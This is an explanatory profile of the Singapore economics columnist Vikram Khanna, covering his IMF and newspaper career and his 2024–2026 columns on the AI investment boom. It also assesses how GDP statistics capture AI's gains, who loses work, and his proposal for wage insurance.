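# Vikram Khanna: career in economics journalism and writing on artificial intelligence

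## Education, the International Monetary Fund and two Singapore newspapers

Vikram Khanna is an economics journalist in Singapore and a senior columnist at The Straits Times, the country's main daily newspaper. He worked at the International Monetary Fund in Washington until 1993, then spent 25 years at The Business Times, Singapore's only business daily, before moving to The Straits Times in 2018. He has written one book and co-written another. In several columns from 2024 to 2026, he discusses artificial intelligence, including whether the investment boom makes sense, whether statistics can show the gains, who loses work or income, and who should own the proceeds.

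The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to member governments that run short of foreign currency and reviews the economic policies of all its members. For most of Khanna's career, Singapore Press Holdings (SPH) published both newspapers he worked for. Its media business is now SPH Media. The Business Times covers companies, markets and economic policy. The Straits Times is a general newspaper and the group's flagship.

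Gross domestic product (GDP) and productivity are recurring measures in Khanna's subject. GDP is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, so GDP equals the total hours people work multiplied by what they produce in an hour. Suppose 100 clerks at an insurer process 1,000 claims a day, and new software lets 50 clerks process the same number. Productivity has doubled from 10 claims per clerk to 20, but GDP is unchanged, leaving aside the price of the software. GDP rises only if the insurer finds more claims to process or the other 50 clerks find something else to produce. Much of the argument about technology and jobs is about what happens to workers like those 50 clerks.

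### Cambridge and the IMF

Khanna studied economics at the University of Cambridge. *Vikram Khanna*, his speaker biography for the Singapore FinTech Festival, lists a BA, an MA and an MPhil. Cambridge normally gives its BA graduates the MA after a few years, with no further study required, so the MPhil is the postgraduate course of the three.

According to *Vikram Khanna*, The Straits Times' page on its columnist, Khanna worked at the IMF from 1987 to 1993 and at The Business Times from 1993 to 2018, and has been at The Straits Times since then. The Singapore FinTech Festival biography and another conference biography, also titled *Vikram Khanna*, on the events site Gevme, instead give "seven years" at the IMF. The difference between the dates is six years, and the figure of seven probably comes from counting both 1987 and 1993. The newspaper's dates are more precise, and there is no reason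 to doubt them.

Khanna's role at the IMF is less clear. *Vikram Khanna*, a short House of Rose Professional profile from his time as associate editor of The Straits Times, describes him as an economist at the Fund. The other three biographies mention only that he worked or "served" there, and none of the four names a department, a country or a publication. His degrees make the description plausible, but only one line in that profile supports it.

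### The Business Times, 1993 to 2018

The Straits Times describes Khanna as associate editor for all of his 25 years at The Business Times. By 2000 he was also writing news reports and a page 2 economics column for the paper. Three of the columns, all from Monday editions, show their range.

In The Business Times of 21 February 2000, Khanna wrote about "foreign talent", the Singaporean phrase for skilled workers from abroad. He opened with Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, as a sign that Singapore was not alone in its preoccupation. Khanna argued that countries unable to attract or keep foreign talent would suffer in the knowledge economy, where value comes mostly from skills and ideas. The editors promoted the column on the front page with the words "Everybody needs foreign IT talent". It appeared less than three weeks before the Nasdaq, the American share index heavy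 with technology companies, reached its dot-com peak. Khanna focused on the shortage of skilled workers at a time when plenty of other commentary was about machines and share prices.

By the summer, enthusiasm for internet companies had faded. On 26 June 2000, The Business Times published a news report by Khanna on a Morgan Stanley forecast for online commerce in Asia. The bank expected online sales between companies to far exceed online sales to consumers, with firms engaged in foreign trade in the lead. It expected consumer sales to grow slowly, except in financial services. The same issue carried a Bloomberg story on Amazon, whose stakes in five other internet retailers had lost more than US$1.5 billion in value.

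Khanna's own column that day was about the state of the region almost three years after Thailand devalued the baht and set off the Asian financial crisis. He judged that the worst was over but that major problems remained and new risks had appeared.

Two years later, in The Business Times of 1 July 2002, Khanna wrote about what had gone wrong in corporate America. He began with Warren Buffett's remark that you find out who has been swimming naked when the tide goes out. Six days earlier, WorldCom, a telecommunications company that had grown enormous during the internet boom, had admitted to misstating billions of dollars in expenses. Khanna had therefore worked as a journalist through one technology boom and its collapse before he wrote about the AI boom.

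In these years Khanna also served on a sub-committee of the government's Economic Review Committee, according to The Straits Times. Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong announced the committee in October 2001, during a recession, to rethink Singapore's development strategy. *Establishment of the Economic Review Committee (ERC)*, a government press statement of 3 December 2001, gives the reasons for the review: rapid technological change and globalisation, the aftermath of the 11 September attacks, and competition from China, which was pushing Singapore out of some industries.

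Deputy Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong chaired the main committee, whose 20 members came from government, the unions and business. Khanna was not one of them. The detailed work went to seven sub-committees, which brought in further people from the public and private sectors:

- taxation, wages, land and the Central Provident Fund (the compulsory savings scheme)
- entrepreneurship and the growth of Singapore-based companies abroad
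- human capital, meaning education and skills
- manufacturing
- service industries
- domestic enterprises
- the impact of economic restructuring on Singaporeans

The government's statement names only the chairmen of the seven sub-committees, and the newspaper does not specify which sub-committee Khanna joined. Each had a very different job. The last was to work out how restructuring would affect Singaporeans and how education and training could keep them employable, which is close to the question Khanna's AI columns take up two decades later. There is no evidence of whether he served on it, so he cannot be credited with any particular recommendation.

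The committee as a whole hoped to finish within nine months but took until February 2003. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Economic Reviews*, an official summary of such exercises, describes two sets of proposals, one of immediate measures to restore competitiveness after the recession and the other a 15-year strategy to make Singapore a globalised, entrepreneurial and diversified economy. According to *Singapore in 2002*, a survey of the country's year, most of the recommendations released in 2002 dealt with human capital.

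### *The Future of the Economy*

Khanna's fullest treatment of automation before his AI columns is *The Future of the Economy* (Powers and Khanna, 2019), a short book of 84 pages in its first listed format. Most of the biographies omit it, but the publisher, Routledge, confirms that he wrote it with John Powers, who was a research fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, part of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The book covers work, growth industries, inequality, infrastructure and the role of government, and its last chapter is about the "Asian developmental state", in which the government actively steers industry and investment. The university lists it as Powers and Khanna (2018). Either year is defensible, since the copyright date is 2019 but a review appeared in December 2018.

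That review, *Powers, John & Vikram Khanna. The Future of the Economy* (Fontefrancesco, 2018), traces the book to a roundtable that the Centre held in January 2017. International experts, senior Singapore officials, companies, academics and World Bank staff discussed labour, productivity, infrastructure and the state, and the book summarises and develops what they said. Because it has two authors and draws on many contributors, any single sentence may not reflect Khanna's personal view.

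Fontefrancesco reports that Powers and Khanna's argument about work starts from the financial crisis of 2008. Companies in Singapore responded by cutting production costs, bringing in labour-saving technology and replacing some permanent staff with temporary workers from staffing agencies. This kept many of them in business, but it causes problems later because relying on temporary workers is a poor way to foster lifelong learning. Powers and Khanna therefore see Singapore's labour market as increasingly precarious, even though it came through the crisis.

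Powers and Khanna propose treating human labour and automation as allies. They call for a thorough reform of what schools and universities teach, to close the gap between the skills students leave with and the ones employers want. They also see a demographic reason for urgency. Many economies will depend on a larger share of older workers while skilled labour grows scarcer, so they will have to upgrade the skills of people already in work to stay competitive. Powers and Khanna expect innovation to create new kinds of employment and new markets. In the insurance example, they expect the 50 clerks who are no longer needed to find other productive work if they are retrained.

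Powers and Khanna do not assume that this works out for everyone. The book also covers the squeeze on the middle class and the growing polarisation of society, and they call redistribution through taxes and transfers "the single most important factor" in protecting vulnerable people from something worse. This is slightly at odds with their claim that the state is becoming less a distributor of resources and a maker of decisions and more a manager of risk, because a state that relies on taxes and transfers is still distributing resources. The two claims fit together if transfers work as insurance, with the government no longer choosing which industries win but paying the people who lose out. Powers and Khanna might not put it that way, but Khanna returns to the question of who pays these people, and with what money, in his columns on AI.

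Fontefrancesco found the book a functional and effective introduction, useful to students and to Western readers who seldom see examples from China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The review criticised it for dealing mostly with the benefits of technology, touching only marginally on environmental harm, and neglecting the imbalance between rich and developing countries. The first criticism is the most relevant to Khanna's writing on AI, since the book already showed optimism about technology in 2018, along with concern about who would miss out.

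### The Straits Times since 2018

Khanna moved to The Straits Times in 2018 as associate editor, the same title he had held at The Business Times. Routledge's author note still places him at The Business Times, presumably because it predates the move. Straits Times Press published his book *Headwinds and Hazards: Economic Snapshots in an Age of Populism* in 2019. The Singapore Press Club (2019) invited its members to the launch on 22 March at SPH's News Centre, where Khanna was to discuss the book and take questions, with the author James Crabtree moderating.

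A month later Khanna presented the book at The Straits Times Book Club, alongside Parag Khanna, a strategy adviser and the author of *The Future Is Asian*. Ho (2019), in *Headwinds, hazards and the Asian future at ST Book Club*, calls Vikram Khanna's book a "new collection", which fits the "snapshots" of the subtitle. The "age of populism" is presumably the period that began with the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election in 2016. Neither the invitation nor Ho's report mentions technology, so *The Future of the Economy* is a better guide to Vikram Khanna's thinking about automation in these years.

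His job title has since changed. The Straits Times now lists Khanna as a senior columnist who has worked there since 2018, "including as associate editor", and reprints of the 2026 columns call him a former associate editor. The date of the change is unclear. His biography on Gevme still calls him associate editor but names the publisher as SPH Media Trust, which took over SPH's newspapers in December 2021. If that biography was up to date when it was written, he changed posts after the takeover.

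A second discrepancy concerns Khanna's role in the Economic Society of Singapore, a non-profit association founded in 1956 whose members come from universities, government and business. It publishes the Singapore Economic Review, an academic journal, and holds conferences on the economy of Singapore and the region. The Straits Times and the three other biographies describe Khanna as one of its vice-presidents. But the Society's *About us* lists five vice-presidents on its 70th council, among them the chief economists of the sovereign wealth fund GIC and of the bank OCBC, and Khanna is not among them or the ordinary council members. The Society is a better authority on its own officers than a newspaper's staff page. Most likely, Khanna was a vice-president for some years and has since stepped down, and the biographies are out of date.

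AI is a modest share of his current writing. Of the ten latest articles shown on his Straits Times page in 2026, seven dealt with the Iran war, oil or the Gulf. They included pieces on the Strait of Hormuz as a tollbooth for the world's oil, the United Arab Emirates' exit from the oil cartel OPEC, the future of Dubai, and the petrodollar, the practice of pricing and selling oil in US dollars. An eighth, on economic warfare, drew on the Stanford finance professor Matteo Maggiori. The other two were about Singapore's AI strategy and why AI's effects don't show up in the data, the latter built around the Nobel prize-winning economist Michael Spence.

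## Whether the AI boom is justified and whether statistics can show its gains

A technology can change the world without repaying its investors. Khanna's columns on the AI boom depend on this distinction, although he does not always maintain it.

### The hype cycle

In a hype cycle, expectations of a new technology run ahead of its use, collapse, and later recover as real uses spread. The research firm Gartner first defined the cycle, according to AuManufacturing.

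Khanna (2024), in *Before it changes the world, AI faces its 'hype cycle'*, opens with the internet, which enthusiasts in the early 1990s correctly said would change the world. Thousands of companies nevertheless made outlandish claims and raised billions of dollars, and most of them disappeared in the bust of 2000 and 2001, when the Nasdaq lost about 80% of its value. Railways and the telegraph had also gone through speculative bubbles followed by mass bankruptcies in the 19th century. Recovering from an 80% fall requires a fivefold rise, and the Nasdaq did not pass its March 2000 peak until 2015, by which time hardly anyone doubted that the internet was useful.

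Khanna's next premise is that AI could reach further than the internet, which mainly changed how people share and find information. AI could automate many cognitive tasks that only humans used to do, and so affect every sector. He says only that this is "plausible". The last premise, that adoption lags behind investment, comes from the standfirst (the summary line under the headline), which editors often write.

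The argument's weak point is that not every hyped technology recovers. Khanna himself lists 3-D printing, virtual reality and blockchain as technologies that have fallen far short of their early promise. Hype alone therefore doesn't show whether AI will turn out like the internet or like blockchain, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about cognitive tasks.

Dismissing a technology early is risky too. Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. By then, the US was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology.

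### Share prices since October 2025

*Bubble trouble haunts the AI-driven US stock market* (Khanna, 2025) appeared in print on 28 October 2025. According to its standfirst, AI will "eventually" be transformational, but the mania is running ahead of itself. The column opens with warnings from Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JP Morgan, that many assets were entering bubble territory, and from the forecaster Gary Shilling that stocks could fall 30%.

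Khanna adds two measures of how expensive shares were. The Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, had been higher only before the crashes of 1929 and 2000. The total value of the US stock market was about 220% of GDP, a record. Khanna attributes the rise mainly to six technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), which had accounted for more than half of the S&P 500's gains since 2024.

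The Shiller ratio is known to make stocks look more expensive relative to current earnings when profits are growing fast. Suppose a company earned $1 a share for five years and then $3 for the next five. Its ten-year average is $2, so at a price of $60 its Shiller ratio is 30, but the price is only 20 times current earnings. INSEAD Knowledge makes a similar point about the AI boom. The ratio, at about 40, was close to its 1999 peak of 45, but the most expensive stocks of the dotcom era were loss-making newcomers, while Nvidia and Google are highly profitable.

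All three main US indexes closed at records on the day the column appeared (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 10/28/2025*, 2025). The S&P 500 kept rising for most of the next year and peaked on 6 October 2026, at least 11% above that day's close. AI shares then fell sharply, and a 3.7% drop in the index on 20 November alone left it more than 10% below its peak (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). The index later recovered part of the loss (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026).

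| Index | 28 October 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Change from first to last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,890.89 | 6,910.39 | 7,401.26 | +7.4% |
| Nasdaq composite | 23,827.49 | 22,617.73 | 24,689.01 | +3.6% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 47,706.37 | 48,147.33 | 51,257.32 | +7.4% |

On 4 December the S&P 500 lost another 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, as The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reported.

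This fits Khanna's caution fairly well but Shilling's 30% figure poorly. A reader who sold everything that morning would have missed almost no gain as of 20 November and a modest one by December 2026. But 13 months is a short test. Alan Greenspan asked about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and the Nasdaq kept climbing for more than three years.

### Will investors get their money back?

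The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are better evidence than an index. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Customers don't increase their spending twelvefold in a year on something useless, so this strongly supports the first half of Khanna's position.

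The same figures are weaker evidence about returns to investors. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Nolan explains that most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, though 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year if it lasted.

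It needs to last for some time, because Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so the amount due within 12 months is about equal to a year's revenue, and the total is about 13 years' worth.

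An investor's return also depends on the price paid. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. They briefly reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, and at one point the company was worth more than $2 trillion, about 29 times its annualised revenue. Troise and Veiga report that the shares closed at $88.30 the next day. Anyone who had bought at the peak was down 23%, although Claude was no less useful than it had been the day before.

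The cloud companies are also under financial strain. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their combined capital investment from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. This weakens the reassuring contrast with the dotcom era, since even very profitable companies now need outside money. They are turning to leases, joint ventures and private credit, so more of the losses in a bust would fall on lenders and landlords.

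Building data centres has so far done surprisingly little for the US economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what GDP would have been without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP. Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which add nothing to US GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production, and the model's estimate of the total effect is also about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

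If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, the same model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. Furman warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth". His estimates also cover only the spending and leave out AI's effect on the productivity of the people who use it, where he sees signs of a gain that are "debatable and not large".

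### Michael Spence's "little bit" of a bubble

Khanna (2026) discusses these questions most fully in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, an interview with the Nobel laureate Michael Spence published in The Straits Times on 4 June 2026. They spoke on the sidelines of the annual conference of the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research. Spence is a former dean of Stanford's business school, and he advises Google and several large investment firms. Khanna presents these roles as giving Spence a close view of the boom, but they also connect him to companies with much to gain or lose from it. The interview also covers job-loss estimates and the ownership of capital, but much of it is about measurement and investment.

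Asked whether AI is a bubble, Spence answered "A little bit." He said that American technology companies are racing each other and the US is racing China. In his account, each company would rather waste some money by overinvesting than risk coming third by investing too little, so the industry can build too much even if nobody is deluded.

Khanna then contrasts sceptics, who expect waste, with optimists, who expect positive long-run returns even if early hopes fail. He himself says history suggests the optimists are more often right. This blurs the distinction his earlier columns relied on, between gains to a country and gains to its investors. The railways benefited the countries that built them, but many of their financiers went bankrupt, as Khanna had written in 2024. A failed AI boom would also probably leave behind less of value than a failed railway boom. Track lasts for decades, whereas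 Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus, and chips go out of date quickly.

Spence named two events that could deflate the bubble: a major security incident that provoked severe regulation, or weak revenue growth at AI developers that forced investors to revalue them. Something like the second happened on a small scale six months later. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%, according to The Brussels Times. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes the deeper worry as whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. Nvidia's chief executive had faced hostile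 questions in the Senate the day before the shares fell, so the fall was not a clean test of Spence's prediction.

### Slow adoption

Spence gave Khanna two reasons why AI's gains might be missing from the statistics. The simpler one is that many of the gains have not happened yet. People adopted ChatGPT quickly, but companies have to invent new business models, change entrenched habits and build systems they can trust. Spence cited the Silicon Valley rule that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

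Khanna had already made much of this argument. In *Speed trap*, Khanna (2025) cites an MIT study that found 95% of companies buying generative AI systems had earned no return on them. His example is a firm that installs AI to process invoices but does not change its approval procedure. Without digital signatures, rules for automatic approval and a way to send doubtful invoices to a human, the AI cannot take over the job. He also describes a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but who got better summaries from a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. Khanna concludes that companies should let employees experiment first, and that governments should pay for AI literacy and small pilots before they subsidise company-wide systems.

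The 95% figure now looks dated, given how much more customers have spent since, but the broader point has held up. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI, whose own effect appears small so far.

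### The $1,500 computer

Spence's other reason is that even real gains may never show up in GDP. He told Khanna that $1,500 now buys what would have been a supercomputer 20 years ago. Khanna then writes, without quoting Spence, that economic data "treats all $1,500 computers the same". This is wrong as a description of American statistics.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP figures, has adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s. If a product improves but its price stays the same, the adjustment treats this as a fall in price and a rise in real output. Suppose a country makes a million computers one year at $1,500 each, and the next year makes a million computers that are ten times better at the same price. Spending is $1.5 billion in both years, so GDP in current dollars does not change. But the computing power of an old machine now costs $150.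 Statisticians therefore record a 90% fall in price, divide the $1.5 billion by 0.1, and report real output of $15 billion in the first year's prices, a tenfold rise.

In practice, "ten times better" has to mean ten times more valuable to buyers, which is harder to establish than a tenfold increase in speed. Statisticians estimate that value from what people pay for different models on sale at the same time. If a machine with the new specification would have cost $6,000 in the first year, the fall to $1,500 is a 75% price cut, and real output rises fourfold instead of tenfold.

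Khanna's claim that the data barely captured the hardware revolution also conflicts with the historical record, since the gains came late but did appear in the official figures. In *Speed trap* he had quoted Robert Solow's 1987 complaint that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and then noted that productivity did improve from the mid-1990s.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle offers a better argument for why a huge technical advance can add little to GDP. She cites William Nordhaus's work on the price of light. An hour of comfortable reading light took three hours of labour to earn in the mid-19th century and under half a second by the late 20th. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of UK GDP. As something becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their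 income on it, so further improvements add less to GDP. If computers are 0.5% of GDP and their quality-adjusted price falls by 20% while spending stays level, real computer output rises by 25%, but GDP rises by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

Spence's argument is stronger for free services, because quality adjustment needs a price to adjust. If a million people who each pay a human tutor $300 a year switch to a free AI tutor that is just as good, they have $300 million to spend on something else. Until they spend it, GDP is $300 million lower, and if the free tutor later becomes twice as good, GDP does not change. Economists can still estimate such benefits, for instance by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service. Smith cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access.

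Prices in medicine are a poor guide to quality. If a hospital reads 1,000 scans at $200 each, its revenue is $200,000 whether it misses 50 cancers without AI or 20 with it. To count the improvement, statisticians would have to value 30 earlier diagnoses, whose benefits arrive years later and depend on much besides the scan. GDP could even fall, since early treatment is often cheaper.

Spence's example is less convincing. He joked that healthcare may improve while doctors spend more time on the golf course, and that "we won’t have data that proves it". If doctors treat the same number of patients in fewer hours, GDP stays the same but output per hour rises, provided the hours are recorded correctly. Survival rates and waiting times would also be evidence of whether care had improved. Spence is right that GDP will miss some of AI's benefits, but other data may capture some of them.

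Mismeasurement also explains less than it seems to. GDP left out the benefits of free search engines and better medicine long before ChatGPT, so such omissions can hide faster growth only if the unmeasured part is growing faster than before. AI may eventually cause that, but most firms hardly use it yet, so slow adoption is the more likely reason the gains are hard to find.

### Regulation

Spence told Khanna that nationalising critical AI infrastructure, as some economists advocate, is "probably a bad idea", especially during a period of rapid innovation, which governments tend to handle badly. He conceded that parts of it could become privately owned, regulated utilities. He also thinks international cooperation is unavoidable. Governments might agree, for instance, to prevent autonomous warfare or the use of AI to attack critical digital infrastructure. Spence has no objection to open-source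 models in general, but thinks that developers, including those in China, will have to close any that prove dangerous.

Khanna cited Claude Mythos as evidence that the industry itself accepts some limits. As of June 2026, Anthropic had restricted the model to a small group of trusted institutions because it considered the model's capabilities too dangerous for general release. Anthropic has since introduced newer models, and in November it announced Claude Mythos 5.2 together with Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public.

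Khanna reports all these views without endorsing any of them. In *Speed trap*, he himself writes that governments must mandate minimum standards for AI governance, covering audits, data privacy, security and explainability. His concern there is with companies that deploy unreliable systems too early. Such rules would apply to the firm automating its invoices, but would not settle whether a developer should release a model like Mythos.

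## Who loses income to AI and who should share its profits

AI could make Singapore richer while many of its better-paid professionals end up earning less. In *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers*, Khanna (2026) argues that the government has prepared well for the growth but poorly for the loss of income. He was writing on 26 February, two weeks after Prime Minister Lawrence Wong presented the 2026 Budget. Khanna approves of the Budget's support for AI, which he calls an "offensive" strategy, but also wants a "defensive" one. This would consist mainly of wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one. He also suggests sharing AI's profits with citizens and investing more in work that AI can't easily take over, such as healthcare, early education and skilled trades.

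### What Budget 2026 offers

Singapore lets companies deduct 400% of what they spend on AI from their taxable profits, up to S$50,000 of spending a year for 2027 and 2028. It taxes company profits at 17%, so a firm that spends S$50,000 deducts S$200,000 and saves S$34,000 in tax, if it has enough profit to use the deduction. An ordinary business expense of the same size would save it S$8,500.

The Budget also created a National AI Council, which Wong chairs, and the Champions of AI programme, which gives firms tailored help. *Singapore's national AI push* (Lee, 2026) describes plans to spread AI across four key sectors, including finance and advanced manufacturing. Workers get clearer AI courses through SkillsFuture, the national training scheme, and those who enrol get six months of free access to premium AI tools.

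People who lose their jobs get much less. SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, which began in 2025, pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who are out of work involuntarily, but only if they earned S$5,000 a month or less. Khanna points out that a financial analyst on S$7,000 or a copywriter on S$8,000 would get nothing.

He isn't asking the government to slow down. A later column is titled *Singapore's AI pivot will require a very different playbook*. According to its summary on The Straits Times' page, the reason is that Singapore has been a world-class base for established multinationals for six decades, but "that game is getting harder". If so, displaced professionals can rely less on another multinational to hire them, which makes the gap in support more serious.

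### Who is losing work so far

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist. Khanna cites the IMF's figure that nearly 60% of employment in advanced economies is exposed, and adds that high-skilled workers face the greatest risk. But in a 2024 paper, the IMF expected roughly half of the exposed jobs to benefit from higher productivity, which leaves about 30% of all jobs where AI might reduce the demand for labour. The 60% figure supports the claim that AI will affect professionals, but it doesn't show that most of them will be worse off.

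Singapore's layoffs are better evidence for Khanna, at least on who is at risk. Ng (2026), in *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts*, reports 4,800 layoffs in the third quarter of 2026, a preliminary figure that is the highest since the pandemic. Professionals, managers, executives and technicians make up about 60% of workers but 90% of those laid off, up from 60–70% a decade ago. These proportions imply that someone in this group is now about six times as likely to be laid off as another worker, compared with at most about one and a half times as likely ten years ago.

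Retrenched workers also take longer to find another job. Ten years ago, 64.6% of them had a new job within six months and 77.9% within a year. Now the figures are 54.9% and 69.8%.

There is less evidence that AI is the cause. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, told Ng that tariffs and conflict in the Middle East had caused most of the restructuring, and that AI was not yet displacing workers. The health minister, Ong Ye Kung, took a similar view in September, according to CNA's *AI replacing certain tasks, but not entire jobs* (2026). Ministers promoting AI have a reason to be reassuring, but their account is consistent with the fact that most American firms were still using AI only lightly.

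Lau did say that some firms are hiring more slowly while they try AI out. Slower hiring could do a lot of harm without showing up in retrenchment statistics. In *Keynote Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at SAP NOW AI Tour*, Tan also acknowledges more cautious hiring in parts of the technology sector, but says demand for technology workers is still growing across the wider economy, where about two-thirds of Singapore's technology jobs are.

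Slower hiring hurts young people most. CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026) reports Wong's concern that automating routine work would also remove what junior staff learn from doing it. Wage insurance doesn't help graduates who never get hired, because they have no previous wage to insure.

### Cheaper services and the demand they create

Michael Spence thinks most estimates of job losses from AI leave out the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Researchers identify the tasks that AI can replace, add them up and project the losses. Spence told Khanna that this is worth doing "so long as you don't stop there". An AI-assisted surgeon may see more patients, and cheaper legal services may lead people to use lawyers more.

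Suppose a law firm reviews 100 contracts a month at ten hours each, or 1,000 hours. AI cuts the time per contract to five hours, and competition halves the price. If clients now send 150 contracts, the firm needs only 750 hours of work, and a quarter of the jobs are at risk. If they send 200, it still needs 1,000 hours, and if they send 250, it has to hire. In general, when price falls in line with the labour required, employment stays level or grows only if the price elasticity of demand is at least one.

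Lower prices probably don't increase demand for every profession's services. A company files one annual tax return however little accountants charge. The money it saves will create work elsewhere, but perhaps not for accountants.

Spence's argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts of mass unemployment, but it doesn't answer Khanna's concern about individual workers. Total employment can stay the same while a compliance officer with 20 years of experience ends up in a job that pays a third less.

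### How wage insurance would work

Khanna cites research showing that displaced workers earn on average 33% less when they find a new job. At that rate, the analyst on S$7,000 a month would earn S$4,690 in a new job, a loss of S$2,310. Insurance that covered half the gap would pay S$1,155 a month, or S$27,720 over two years, and raise the analyst's monthly income to S$5,845.

Unlike unemployment benefit, the payment starts only when the worker takes a job. Khanna thinks this encourages people to return to work promptly instead of waiting for a position that may never appear.

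His evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Most had to enter training to keep receiving extended unemployment benefits, but those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, with no training requirement. If their new job paid US$50,000 a year or less, the insurance covered up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of US$10,000.

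Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit of 50 to measure the effect of wage insurance. Workers just under and just over 50 should be very similar, except that only the older ones can get the insurance. But US disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To correct for this, the researchers measured the difference between the two age groups among workers whose employers' layoffs had not qualified for trade assistance, and subtracted it. Their data covered 76,500 workers.

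Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference faded to zero after four years. Their earnings over four years, excluding the insurance payments, were more than US$18,000 higher than the US$68,630 average among workers who just missed the age limit. Their first spell out of work was about three months shorter.

Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the subsidy pushes people into bad jobs, judging by starting pay and the size and age of the new employers. They attribute this to two effects that roughly cancel. Insured workers are less choosy, which lowers their pay, but they also return to work sooner, which raises it because offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. The insurance did not make people more likely to change industry, though its early supporters had hoped it would.

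The comparison group could get training and extended benefits, so the study compares wage insurance with other available help rather than with no help. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study using data from Virginia, also found an early gain in employment, but suggested that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects.

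Trials abroad had weaker results. A Canadian scheme covered 75% of the gap but required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few claimed it. A German scheme, which required workers to apply before starting the new job, also had low take-up. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded many of them.

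### Whether the American results apply to Singapore

Khanna reports the main results accurately, but he omits the age limit, the pay ceiling and the US$10,000 maximum. He proposes a very different scheme, with wage insurance "uncapped by income". The table is based on an assumed 33% pay cut and the exchange rate in his column, about S$1.27 to the US dollar.

| Old monthly pay | New monthly pay | Half the gap, per month | Total over two years | Total under the US limits, if aged 50 or over |
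|---|---|---|---|---|
| S$5,000 | S$3,350 | S$825 | S$19,800 | about S$12,700 |
| S$7,000 | S$4,690 | S$1,155 | S$27,720 | about S$12,700 |
| S$8,000 | S$5,360 | S$1,320 | S$31,680 | nothing |
| S$15,000 | S$10,050 | S$2,475 | S$59,400 | nothing |

Under the American rules, the analyst would get less than half as much, and the copywriter would get nothing because the copywriter's new salary would be just over US$50,000 a year. A scheme with no limits would pay the most to people who had been earning the most. Singapore could avoid this by capping the payment instead of the worker's income, so that the copywriter would still be covered.

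The study's pay ceiling excluded most highly paid workers, so it is weak evidence about them. But it found similar effects across education levels, which is mildly encouraging for graduates. It measured the effect only around age 50. Hyman and colleagues think younger workers might be more willing to change industry, since they have more years to benefit from new skills.

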